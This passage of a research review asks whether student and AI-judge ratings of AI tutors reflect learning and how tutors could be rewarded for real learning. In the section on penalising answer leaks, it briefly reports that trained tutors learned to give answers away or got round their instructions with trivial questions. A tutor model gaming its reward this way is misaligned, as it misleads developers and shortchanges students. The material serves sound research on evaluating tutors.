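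In NUMI, about 3,200 students in the mastery group took the delayed test, which gave a standard error of 1.7 points for the comparison between AI and no AI. With the same precision, a trial comparing bullets with prose would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 4.8 points. The whole AI tutor seems to have added less than that, so a trial of layout alone would probably need more students or several test questions on each topic.

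## Do ratings of helpfulness track what was learned?

Ratings of helpfulness sometimes track what was learned, but not reliably enough to replace a test. In one experiment, physics students felt they had learned less from the classes that taught them more. In another, people were about equally satisfied with an AI agent whether its explanations were useful or empty. Ratings are more informative when people give them after a test or judge a specific kind of help. AI judges can also rate teaching, but they don't always agree with human raters, and none of the studies below checked the AI ratings against what students later remembered.

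### Classes that taught more but felt worse

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared lectures with active classes in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. They randomly divided the students into two groups for two classes late in the semester, and 149 students completed the study. One group had an active class on forces in balance and then a lecture on fluids. The other studied the same topics in the same order but had the lecture first.

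In the lectures, the instructor solved example problems while students listened and filled in the answers. In the active classes, students tried each problem in small groups before the instructor gave them the same solution. Both groups had the same slides and handouts. At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question test written by a researcher who had not seen the teaching materials.

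Students felt they had learned less from the active classes than from the lectures, by 0.56 SD, but they scored 0.46 SD higher on the tests after the active classes. They also rated the teaching in the lectures more highly and would have preferred all their physics classes to be taught that way. A university that chose between the two methods by student ratings would have picked the one from which students learned less. Students took the tests straight after class, so the experiment does not show how much of the advantage lasted.

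### Why ease feels like learning

A likely reason is fluency. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, by Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, defines fluency as how easy it feels to take in information. People seem to treat this ease as a sign that they understand, which is often reasonable because familiar material is usually easier to follow. But a lecture can also feel easy because the lecturer speaks smoothly, and that doesn't mean the listener will remember it.

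Deslauriers and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which Carpenter and colleagues showed people a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who avoided eye contact, spoke unclearly and lacked flow. Viewers of the less fluent lecturer expected to remember less but recalled just as much. Witherby and Carpenter (2022) similarly found that fluency in online lectures did not affect what students learned, but biased their judgements of their own learning and of the instructor.

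Fluency may also explain the physics results. Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 of the students, of whom 15 found the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures and 14 described frustration or confusion. In a statistical model, students who agreed that "the instructor was effective at teaching" rated their feeling of learning 0.51 SD higher, and the type of class made no significant difference once the model included this answer. Deslauriers and colleagues treat the statement as a measure of fluency because students in further interviews took it to mean clarity, organisation and flow. But the statement is also close to asking students whether the class taught them anything, so the video experiments are better evidence that fluency itself changes people's judgements.

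A pupil comparing the two answers about the seasons could make the same mistake. Answer (a) is easy to skim and looks complete. Answer (b) ends with a question about Australia, and a pupil who hesitates over it might conclude that the explanation was poor. This is only an inference, because the lecture experiments varied a speaker's delivery, not the layout of a text. But it fits the flyer and recipe studies, two of which found that bullets raised readers' opinion of a text.

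An explanation that is easy to read can also be a good one. Simpler wording improved comprehension in the experiment by Guidroz and colleagues, and words such as "because" can make an explanation easier to follow and more informative. A developer therefore can't improve teaching just by making answers harder to read.

### Noisy, unrelated or pointing the wrong way

Suppose one answer teaches pupils more than another, and let p be the chance that a pupil rates the better-teaching answer higher. Ratings are noisy if p is between 50 and 100 percent, unrelated to learning if p is 50 percent, and misleading if p is below 50 percent. The difference matters most when a developer collects many ratings. The results below assume that 101 pupils judge independently and the majority decides.

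| Chance that one pupil prefers the better-teaching answer | Relation of ratings to learning | Chance that the majority of 101 pupils prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Noisy | 98% |
| 50% | Unrelated | 50% |
| 40% | Wrong way | 2% |

Collecting more ratings averages out noise, but it doesn't help when ratings are unrelated to learning, and it makes matters worse when higher ratings go with less learning. Asking one AI judge 101 times is not the same as asking 101 pupils, because the judge's biases don't cancel out.

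A correlation between ratings and test scores does not show which case applies. Suppose two pupils, Ana and Ben, each study two topics, one with an answer like (a) and the other with an answer like (b). They rate both answers out of 10 and take a test on each topic.

| | Test score after (a) | Test score after (b) | Rating of (a) | Rating of (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

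Ratings and scores correlate at 0.90 across the four pairs of numbers, because Ana learns more than Ben and gives higher ratings. But each pupil gives the higher rating to the answer that taught them less, so preference optimization on these ratings would favour the less effective answers.

The physics experiment is evidence that students can give higher ratings to teaching from which they learn less. The video experiments support a weaker claim, that a feature can affect ratings without affecting learning. If a chat model learned to be fluent in this sense, its ratings would rise, but its pupils would learn the same amount as before.

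### Satisfaction with AI explanations

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) report the experiment that most directly compares ratings of explanations with learning. They asked 189 American adults to choose the best ages for people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the correct ages after each one. A third saw nothing else, a third also saw an empty explanation, and a third also saw a useful one. Everyone then took a test of ten more cases without explanations.

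In one case, the best age to claim was 70. The empty explanation was that claiming at 70 would bring the most money in the long run, which participants could already tell from the answer. The useful explanation was that the person would live a long time, so it was worth waiting for larger monthly payments.

| Explanation during practice | Average error on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
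| Empty | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 2.52 years |

People who had read useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had read empty ones (p = 0.0025). There was weaker evidence that they also made smaller errors than people who had read no explanation (p = 0.073). Yet the two groups that read explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI agent, within half a point on a seven-point scale. The group with useful explanations agreed slightly more (by 0.30 SD) that the explanations had helped them understand, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.091).

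Satisfaction with the agent therefore did not show which explanations taught something. Some of the empty explanations were vague in the same way as the line "Several factors influence the seasons" in answer (a). One stated that the best ages depended on "the factors provided" and listed them, without explaining how any of them mattered. However, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and gave the test immediately after practice.

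Helpfulness ratings can also favour an explanation that misleads, as they did with the one-sided arguments in the false-trust study by Palod and colleagues.

Ratings and performance agreed better in an experiment on checking AI answers. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people AI answers about fictional company documents. Some answers contained claims that the documents contradicted or did not support. Participants could open the documents while they answered quiz questions. Each person used four displays, which gave progressively more information about suspect sentences.

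| Display | Quiz accuracy |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| A different colour for each type of problem | 87.5% |
| Two colours and a written explanation | 86.9% |

Afterwards, participants tended to rank displays with more information as more useful. They were right that highlighting helped. The written explanations brought no measurable gain, but the difference between 87.5 and 86.9 percent is too small to show that they did harm (p = 0.84). Overall, the pattern looks more like noise than a tendency to prefer less helpful displays.

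Kamei and colleagues also found that people opened the documents less often when given written explanations, about 9 times per 20 answers instead of 12. The evidence for this is weak, but it suggests one way a welcome feature could reduce learning, by replacing work people would otherwise do themselves. The experiment measured how well people answered with the documents available, so it did not test learning.

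### Help with the task in hand

A student may rate a tool highly because it helped them finish an assignment, and the rating may be an accurate measure of that help. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues, 2026) studied 18 university students learning to write unit tests, short programs that check whether other code works. Ten used a general AI assistant such as ChatGPT, which could write the tests for them. Eight used TestCompass, which pointed out what they had not yet tested but left them to write the tests.

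Students rated the general assistants 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness and TestCompass 3.3. All ten users of a general assistant gave it a 4 or 5, compared with three of the eight TestCompass users. The quality of their work differed less clearly. On the first program, their tests covered 90.8 percent of the required behaviours with a general assistant and 85.4 percent with TestCompass. On the second, they covered 96.2 and 89.4 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

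These results don't show that the students misjudged the tools. A study of 18 people can easily miss a real difference, and both averages favoured the general assistants. Students also had their tool available throughout, so coverage measured how well they performed with its help. The TestCompass group spent 22 to 27 minutes per program working on the tests themselves, while the other group spent 9 to 11 minutes. That extra practice might have taught them more, but Fang and colleagues gave no later test without AI.

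Some students may have had this distinction in mind, though their helpfulness ratings alone would not have shown it. Three who rated a general assistant highly for helpfulness gave it only 1 or 2 out of 5 when asked whether they would recommend it to future students. Another wrote that they wanted to know "How to code without using AI systems?"

The largest set of ratings comes from an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,235 pieces of student code. An AI tutor gave feedback whenever the code failed a check, and students rated this feedback 3,869 times. The two highest ratings were "helpful, all fixed" and "helpful, not all fixed", so students were partly rating whether their code now worked.

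The researchers used an AI judge to label each message's features and decide whether students had acted on it. With the other measures held constant, the odds of a helpful rating were about 54 percent higher when a student acted on all of the feedback than when they acted on none. The odds were 42 percent higher when the feedback gave correct and relevant guidance, and 41 percent lower when it identified the student's mistake. Students may have disliked being told what was wrong without being shown what to do next.

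These patterns explain very little of the variation in ratings. On a scale where 0 means that a statistical model predicts no better than the overall average, the full model scored 0.0064. A model with only students' actions scored 0.0047 and one with only the teaching features scored 0.0048, so neither set predicted much, although Niousha and colleagues emphasise that the actions predicted ratings more consistently. The study did not measure learning, so it can show what went with a high rating but not whether the rating was deserved.

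### What students believe AI does for them

People can also misjudge the effect of AI as a whole. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment with 211 students, access to AI raised scores on the immediate test by 7.2 percentage points, from 56.3 percent. But students with AI rated their knowledge about the same as those without it. Their ratings were 0.1 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, which is indistinguishable from zero.

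A week later, after a second test without AI, students estimated how many questions they had got right and how many they would have got right in the other group. Those who had worked without AI thought using it would have raised their score by 25.5 points, while those allowed to use it thought it had raised theirs by 3.0. The measured effect was 3.9 points (p = 0.068), which corresponds to a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.3 to +8.1.

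Students without AI access greatly overestimated its benefit, while the average estimate from those with access was close. Using the tool on this task may have corrected their expectations. A close average can still include large individual errors, though, and students in both groups underestimated their own scores, putting them at about 37 or 38 percent when the true average was 51. The estimates of benefit were also about having AI at all, and a student who judges that correctly might still misjudge which of two AI answers taught more.

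Students with AI also enjoyed the task about 11 percent more (p = 0.063). Enjoyment and learning rose together here, which counts against a general rule that people learn less from methods they enjoy.

### AI judges of teaching

An AI judge doesn't have to rely on a learner's feeling of understanding. It can check an answer for specific features of good teaching. Maurya and colleagues (2025) proposed eight such features for judging an AI tutor's reply to a student who has made a mistake:

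- It recognises the mistake.
- It points to where the mistake is.
- It avoids revealing the answer.
- It gives correct and relevant guidance.
- It makes the next step clear.
- It is consistent with what the student has said.
- Its tone is encouraging or neutral.
- It sounds natural.

Niousha and colleagues had GPT-4.1 apply this list to the Berkeley feedback, and two people labelled 20 of the same exchanges. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

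κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two judges agree on 85 percent of labels and would agree on 70 percent by chance, kappa is 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1. The average kappa between the two people was 0.76, while GPT-4.1's kappas with them were 0.65 and 0.44. Twenty exchanges are too few for precise figures, and newer models may do better.

Adak and colleagues report that the AI judges in Maurya and colleagues' work did not match human labels for every feature. They also describe automatic assessment as still imperfect in the BEA 2025 shared task, a research competition on judging AI tutors' teaching ability. AI judges also have general biases, such as a preference for lists.

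Better agreement with people would not prove that the features lead to learning. In the Berkeley data, students were more likely to act on feedback that had the desired features, but for most features they were not much more likely to apply it correctly. The exception was feedback that revealed the answer. When feedback gave the answer away, students correctly applied 68 percent of the advice they acted on in the first semester and 79 percent in the second, compared with 51 and 53 percent when it didn't. Niousha and colleagues suggest that students were copying the answer. This feedback got lower marks for teaching but was followed by better immediate results.

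The checklist also made it hard to tell good tutors apart, because a tutor could pass nearly every check and still have much to improve. Both Berkeley tutors met each criterion in about 88 percent of messages or more, and both had an acceptable tone in every message.

A developer also cannot judge how well a model teaches by how well it solves problems. Adak and colleagues report that models good at one are not necessarily good at the other on MathTutorBench, a set of tests for AI mathematics tutors. A strong solver may give the student the full solution. The benchmark's teaching scores come partly from models trained to evaluate teaching, so they too are estimates of quality rather than measurements of what a student learned.

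### How few studies measure both

To test whether teaching-quality scores predict learning, researchers need both the scores and a measure of learning for the same tutors. Adak and colleagues surveyed 88 studies and found that few measured enough to do this.

| Strongest evidence | Number of studies | Studies with at least this level of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of a component or single response | 12 | 88 |
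| Teaching quality | 49 | 76 |
| Results on a task, or behaviour in the conversation | 17 | 27 |
| Learning by human students | 9 | 10 |
| Transfer or delayed retention | 1 | 1 |

For 49 of the 88 studies, the strongest evidence is an assessment of teaching quality. A careful study of teaching quality can be better work than a poor study of learning, and many of the 88 were not meant to measure learning. But even among the studies that came closer to measuring it, few did. Ten of the 62 studies with an explicit teaching strategy measured human learning, as did ten of the 34 that reported some result for the learner or the task.

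One study in the survey shows why the extra step is necessary. Ruffle&Riley, a tutoring system in which two AI agents hold a conversation, engaged students more than reading did but gave them no significant short-term advantage in learning.

### When ratings are more informative

A test can correct a false feeling of understanding. Shymanski and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people overrated their understanding of an AI system after reading explanations, then lowered their ratings after a test. In their own study, participants gave ratings after the Social Security test, which showed them how far each choice was from the best one. They tended to make smaller errors if they rated the practice section as better preparation (a correlation of −0.39) or agreed more strongly that the explanations had helped them (−0.32).

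Satisfaction with the agent was almost uncorrelated with error (−0.07). This measure included general statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", while the more informative ratings were about preparation for the test or help with understanding the cases. Ratings therefore seem more useful when they are about something specific. But as with Ana and Ben, the correlations may mostly show that people who did well gave higher ratings. They do not show that people could tell which kind of explanation would teach them more.

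People who know more about a subject may also be better judges of their own learning. In the physics experiment, the feeling of learning matched test scores more closely among students with more prior knowledge. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomised trial, medical students who experienced both kinds of session felt they had learned more from the active one. The researchers suggest that this result may differ from the Harvard one because the medical students had more experience, and a twelve-year-old asking about the seasons has much less.

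How a teacher runs a class also affects its ratings. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* found that 67.5 percent of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in lecture-based classes. As the title indicates, how instructors supported the activities explained part of students' negative views. Early in another course, at Harvard, an instructor spent 20 minutes explaining that effective learning can feel difficult. By the end of the semester, more than 65 percent of students reported a better opinion of active learning, though there was no comparison group.

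Ratings matter for another reason, which is that students may stop using a tutor they dislike. Suppose that tutor A raises test scores by 10 points among students who use it, but only 40 percent do. Tutor B raises them by 6 points, and 80 percent use it. If the tutors do nothing for other students, the average gains are

- tutor A: 0.40 × 10 = 4.0 points
- tutor B: 0.80 × 6 = 4.8 points.

Tutor B does more good overall even though it teaches each user less. Unpopular teaching methods can also fall out of use. Deslauriers and colleagues cite a survey in which a third of instructors who tried active teaching went back to lectures, many of them because students complained. A school that ignored ratings could choose an excellent tutor that few pupils use.

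## How can a tutor be trained and tested for learning instead of approval?

Developers can instruct a model to teach, reward it for teaching well, or reward it when a student does better afterwards. The rewards tried so far mostly come from AI judges and simulated students, and simulated students often don't behave like real ones. A five-month trial with real students raised scores on an unaided exam, but it changed the exercises and not the chatbot's style. To test the effect of style, researchers would need roughly 800 learners and a delayed test.

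### Instructions

Telling a model how to teach takes almost no effort. LearnLM's instructions in the British trial covered style, including one-line messages in plain text, but many tutoring instructions mainly cover when to give the answer. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told their programming tutor to avoid giving answers until a student had made a substantial effort. When one student asked outright for the answer to an exercise about odd numbers, the tutor asked what the student had tried so far.

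The model then has to keep following such instructions throughout a conversation. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports that Google trained LearnLM on human preferences to make it better at this. The method works but needs many human comparisons. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google has since built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its general Gemini models.

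Models without this training often gave away the solution. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, had several models tutor a simulated student in mathematics. GPT-4o, which they had told to behave like a tutor, gave away the solution in 35 percent of conversations, DeepSeek V3 in 47 percent and the largest Qwen2.5 model in 61 percent. These models are old now, and newer ones may do better.

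Tutors can also stop following their instructions as a conversation goes on. Adak and colleagues describe language tutors that drifted from the difficulty level they had been told to use, much as the tutors in the *TeachLM* project grew wordier in long conversations. *Sherpa* (2026), a method for training AI teachers, reduces drift by keeping a draft of the solution available to the model throughout the conversation, which helped small models most.

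### What teaching rubrics reward

Correcting a reward model for length or lists removes a known bias, but developers still have to decide what to reward instead. One option is a teaching rubric. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, had an AI judge read each practice conversation and award one point for each of five qualities:

- It manages cognitive load.
- It inspires active learning.
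- It deepens metacognition (students' awareness of their own thinking).
- It stimulates curiosity.
- It adapts to the learner.

In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) used a rubric to evaluate tutor messages individually. GPT-4o checked whether each message was accurate, helped the student progress, identified the error, gave a useful hint, withheld the final answer and encouraged the student. It then gave an overall score from 1 to 10.

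Neither list of criteria mentions bullets or completeness. A judge biased towards lists could still score a tidy list highly for managing cognitive load, and a rubric can favour fuller messages without mentioning length. To meet four of the six criteria in the second rubric, a message must include something extra, such as a hint or encouragement. Human tutors' messages averaged 6.97 on this rubric, and GPT-4o's averaged 9.40. Many of the human messages were short and only asked the student to try again, so weaker teaching may explain some of the gap.

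One example shows what the rubric rewards and misses. In a math problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 for half a dozen, and a student thinks she makes $60 profit on each dozen. The table compares three possible replies to the student, the third from the tutor that Scarlatos and colleagues trained. The last column is a separate model's prediction.

| Reply by | Content | Length | Rubric score | Predicted chance that the student's next answer is correct |
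|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | It isn't $60, because the strawberries cost money; try again | 14 words | 4 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | The profit on half a dozen is $5; now work out the total | About 54 words | 10 | 59% |
| Trained tutor | First find the cost of half a dozen: what is $50 divided by 2? | About 44 words | 10 | 84% |

GPT-4o got full marks even though it solved half the problem for the student, because the rubric only requires a tutor to withhold the final answer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a stricter standard, under which judges could reject a tutor for dominating the conversation. This creates some incentive not to lecture.

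### Rewarding the student's next reply

A rubric rewards what a judge considers good teaching, whatever the student does next. *StudentSim* (2026), a project to train simulated students, contrasts this with rewards based on how a student responds. Scarlatos and colleagues combined the two:

1. They collected four possible tutor messages for each point in a conversation, one from a human tutor and three from language models of different quality.
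2. A model trained on tutoring conversations predicted the chance, y, that the student's next answer would be correct.
3. GPT-4o scored the message on the rubric, and the researchers rescaled this score to a number r between 0 and 1.
4. They combined the two as score = λy + (1 − λ)r, with λ = 0.5, so both counted equally.
5. When two messages differed by more than 0.1, they formed a training pair in which the higher score won.
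6. They trained a small Llama model on these pairs by preference optimization.

In the strawberry example, GPT-4o's message would score 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.795, and the trained tutor's would score 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.92. Both messages get 1 on the rubric, so the difference comes from the predicted reply, and it is large enough for the two messages to form a pair.

After training, the model's average predicted chance of getting a correct reply was 65 percent. It was 49 percent for GPT-4o, even with instructions to aim for correct replies, and 45 percent for human tutors. The trained model's rubric score of 9.37 was almost the same as GPT-4o's.

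This kind of reward could discourage unnecessary length. Scarlatos and colleagues noticed that human messages were often better than GPT-4o's at drawing out correct replies because they were concise, though they scored lower on the rubric. But a tutor can also make a correct reply more likely by asking an easier question, like 50 divided by 2. The trained tutor mostly asked for more than simple arithmetic, such as how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB per minute. A developer who set λ too high might still get a tutor that asks only trivial questions.

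Two university students compared the tutors on 50 messages and preferred the trained one, both on the rubric and on the likely success of the student's reply. But they hardly agreed on which message would work best, with rankings that correlated at 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement. No real students took part as learners in the training or the test, and the conversations were between paid tutors and GPT-3.5 playing a student.

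### Solving the problem or giving the answer away

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues rewarded whole conversations. A small Qwen model acted as the tutor and a Llama model as the student, for up to 16 turns. Afterwards the student model attempted the problem several times, and its share of correct answers gave the first part of the reward. For the second part, an AI judge checked twice whether the tutor had leaked the answer and twice whether it had been helpful. If any of the four verdicts was negative, the tutor lost a penalty, λ:

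reward = share of correct answers − λ × (1 if any verdict was negative, otherwise 0).

Suppose a student reaches 100 percent when a tutor states the answer and 50 percent when a tutor only gives hints.

- With λ = 0, stating the answer earns 1.0 and hinting earns 0.5.
- With λ = 0.75, stating the answer earns 1.0 − 0.75 = 0.25 and hinting still earns 0.5.

Training therefore favours the hints once λ exceeds 0.5. For each problem, the researchers ran eight conversations and trained the tutor to make its messages from the ones with above-average reward more likely. They trained on 10,000 problems and tested the tutors on another 500, using a different AI judge to detect leaks.

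| Tutor | Gain in student model's success (percentage points) | Conversations that leaked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o told to tutor | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With no penalty for revealing the answer, the tutor learned to give it away nine times out of ten. A penalty of λ = 0.75 cut leaks to about one in ten, and the student model still did much better than before the conversation. Leaks rose to 18.4 percent at λ = 1 before falling again, so a developer can't assume that a higher penalty means fewer leaks. Tutors trained with low penalties also got round their instructions, for example by asking "2+3=?" when the answer was 5.

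The gain in success is closer to assisted performance than to learning, because the student model still had the whole conversation in its context and could copy any answer from it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring learning properly would require a delayed test of transfer.

LearnLM's low score is also a reason for caution, because a poor score with a simulated student doesn't mean that real students will fail to benefit. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM withholds too much when students need direct help. Yet in the British classroom trial, students with a supervised LearnLM did at least as well as students with human tutors. The two results can both be right, since the problems and instructions were different and the supervisors edited some messages.

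Training a model to tutor can also make it worse at mathematics. When the researchers trained Qwen to imitate conversations that the judges had approved, its score on a set of competition-style problems fell from 75.4 to 66.0 percent. The score of a version trained with rewards fell only to 73.6 percent. If a tutor makes more mistakes, they could easily cancel the benefit of its better questions.

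### Looking further ahead than the next reply

Sometimes the best question to ask a student is one they are less likely to get right. According to Adak and colleagues, *Beyond Pedagogical Principles* (Shi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how useful a message is by simulating how the conversation might continue after it.

Suppose a pupil believes that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. The tutor could ask whether Australia is in the southern hemisphere, which the pupil will probably get right. Or it could ask how distance could explain why Australia has winter in June, which might confuse the pupil at first. The developer simulates ten continuations of each question, and by the end the pupil can explain the seasons in three after the easy question and six after the hard one. Rewarding the tutor for this final result would favour the hard question, even though rewarding it for the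 pupil's next reply would favour the easy one.

Looking ahead makes the reward less precise. With ten continuations of each, the difference of 30 percentage points has a standard error of about 21 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Adak and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which scores for single messages are easy to train on but also easy to exploit, while delayed outcomes reflect learning more closely but are noisier.

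*Sherpa* rewards the tutor for how much a simulated student improves over the conversation, and uses several types of student. *PEARL* (2026) has a judge score several aspects of teaching separately in each finished conversation. Both still depend on simulated students.

### How simulated students differ from real ones

Some of the researchers who trained the strawberry tutor later checked how realistic simulated students are (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*). They took about 1,900 mathematics conversations between pupils and human tutors on Eedi, had a simulator write the pupil's next message at each point, and compared it with what the pupil had actually written. Some simulators were large models instructed to act like a student, and others were small models trained on real pupils' messages.

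| | Real pupils | GPT-4.1 with instructions and an example conversation | Small Llama model trained on pupils' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of message | 4.1 words | 10.9 words | 2.3 words |
| Same type of message as the real pupil (e.g. an answer or a question) | – | 51% | 68% |
| Same mistake, where the real pupil made one | – | 3% | 5% |

Even a perfect simulator would not match every message, because pupils are unpredictable, but the large models' errors were also systematic. They gave correct answers and asked for information too often, and they went off topic too rarely. When a tutor suggested entering the answer, one model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D," whereas the real pupil had written only "yes".

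The simplest instructions in this test came almost unchanged from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' work. Given these instructions, GPT-4.1 reproduced a pupil's actual mistake only 2 percent of the time. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a smaller model as their student, so the figure doesn't apply exactly to their work, but it is hard to see how a tutor could learn to correct pupils' misconceptions from a student that seldom has them.

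Simulated students are probably even less useful for judging answer style. Adak and colleagues report that teachers found them unrealistically attentive. A language model reads all seven bullets of answer (a), while a twelve-year-old may stop after three. A tutor trained only on such students could write longer and longer answers without losing reward. Training simulators on real pupils' messages makes them sound more like pupils, but it may not make them tire or lose track as easily.

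A simulator would be useful here only if it reacted to a change of style as real students do. To check that, researchers would first have to run an experiment with real students. Scarlatos and colleagues recommend testing any AI tutor on real students before wide use.

### Five months of better-chosen exercises

Chung and colleagues ran such a test, but on the choice of exercises instead of the wording of explanations. Their course taught Python programming at ten high schools in Taipei from January to June 2025. All students had the same lessons and chatbot. Half worked through a fixed series of exercises from easy to hard, while a program chose the difficulty of the next exercise for the other half.

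The program estimated each student's starting level, speed of learning and highest attainable level. After every exercise, it updated these estimates using a language model's assessment of how many serious attempts the student had needed and whether the student had used the chatbot to understand the problem or just to get the answer. It then simulated many possible series of exercises and assigned the first exercise from the series with the best predicted result.

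At the end, students took a written exam in person without digital devices. Among the 770 students analysed, those with adaptive exercises scored 0.15 SD higher (95 percent confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.28). The gain was 0.215 SD for beginners but only 0.008 SD for students who already knew some Python. Chung and colleagues equate the average gain with six to nine months of schooling, but that conversion assumes students normally gain 0.2 to 0.3 SD in a year, which may not hold for a first programming course.

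Both groups completed about the same number of exercises. The adaptive group seems to have gained by spending more time and making more attempts on them, though the researchers can't be sure because they did not randomise time or attempts. An AI judge also rated this group's use of the chatbot as more productive. The chatbot had the same instructions for both groups, which suggests that a well-chosen exercise can improve the conversation without any change to the tutor's style.

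The trial sensibly combined easily collected measurements with a real test. The program used AI judgements to decide what to do next, but the researchers judged the result by an exam that the program could not directly influence. The exam scores could have revealed misleading AI judgements. A developer could test explanation styles in the same way, by comparing two chatbots that explain differently but use the same exercises.

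### An experiment on bullets, coverage and hedging

The most useful experiment would change three features independently. Each pupil would read one version of an explanation:

| Feature | One half of the pupils | The other half | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Bullets with bold labels | Paragraphs | The wording, including "because" and "so" |
| Coverage | The seven ideas that explain the seasons | The same seven and seven related facts | The explanation itself |
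| Hedging | Plain statements | "I think" or "probably" before some of them | The facts |

Combining two layouts, two levels of coverage and two kinds of wording gives eight versions. A computer would assign each pupil a version at random. Testing several topics would be better than testing one, because a result for the seasons might not hold for fractions or the French Revolution.

Pupils would take a short test, read the explanation and then rate it. A month later, without the explanation or any AI, they would explain why there are seasons (retention) and work out what would change if the Earth's axis tilted twice as far (transfer). Markers would not know which version a pupil had read. The researchers should also record reading time, since an exhaustive answer is worse if pupils take twice as long to learn the same amount from it.

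The number of pupils depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d².

The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5 percent risk of finding an effect where there is none, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of finding an effect that exists. For d = 0.2, about the size of the gain among beginners in Taipei, this gives

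n = 2 × 7.85 / 0.04 ≈ 393,

or 786 pupils in total. The same 786 can answer all three questions. Half of them read bullets and half read paragraphs, and each half contains equal numbers with short and exhaustive answers and with plain and hedged wording. Each of the eight versions then needs only about 98 readers.

The test beforehand reduces this number, because it accounts for some of the differences between pupils. If its scores correlate at 0.6 with the final scores, the researchers need only 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 times as many pupils:

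786 × 0.64 ≈ 503.

It takes far more pupils to find out whether one feature changes the effect of another. Bullets might do no harm in a short answer but break up the reasoning in an exhaustive one. To measure this, the researchers would calculate

(bullets − paragraphs, in exhaustive answers) − (bullets − paragraphs, in short answers).

Each of the four averages now comes from a quarter of the pupils instead of half, which doubles its variance. Combining four averages instead of two doubles the variance again, so the result has four times the variance of a simple comparison. Detecting a difference of 0.2 SD therefore takes about 4 × 786 = 3,144 pupils, or about 2,012 with the earlier test. A first trial should probably concentrate on the three separate effects.

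Several practical matters would raise the numbers:

- If a fifth of the pupils miss the final test, the researchers need to start with 786 / 0.8 ≈ 983.
- Testing three features gives three chances of a false alarm. Keeping the overall risk near 5 percent takes about 1,050 pupils.
- If whole classes of 25 read the same version and classmates' scores correlate at 0.1, the trial needs 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times as many pupils, or about 2,670.

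These sample sizes are still manageable, since the Taipei course began with 1,047 students and online platforms have many more. With 786 pupils, the 95 percent confidence interval would extend about 0.14 SD either side of the estimate, so an estimate of zero would rule out large harm from bullets but not a loss of 0.1 SD.

The experiment should collect ratings from every pupil. In the LearnLM trial, only 27 of the 165 students answered the final survey, so their ratings of human or AI tutoring (3.9 out of 5) and of written hints (3.6) are too uncertain to compare with what they learned. AI judges would compare the same eight versions.

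Researchers could then check, for each feature, whether the version that wins approval is also the one pupils learn more from. If pupils and AI judges both preferred bullets but pupils who read them scored lower a month later, developers would have a reason to correct for that preference in tutoring. If the later scores were the same for both layouts, developers could keep the bullets.

The result for hedging would be harder to interpret, because hedges can't protect pupils from errors if every explanation is correct. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to include some errors in the trial, compare hedges on only the wrong statements with hedges everywhere, and correct the errors after the final test.

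A developer who used the findings to train a new tutor would have to test it on new pupils. Rewarding short paragraphs might shorten them but also produce more confident mistakes, as happened when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.
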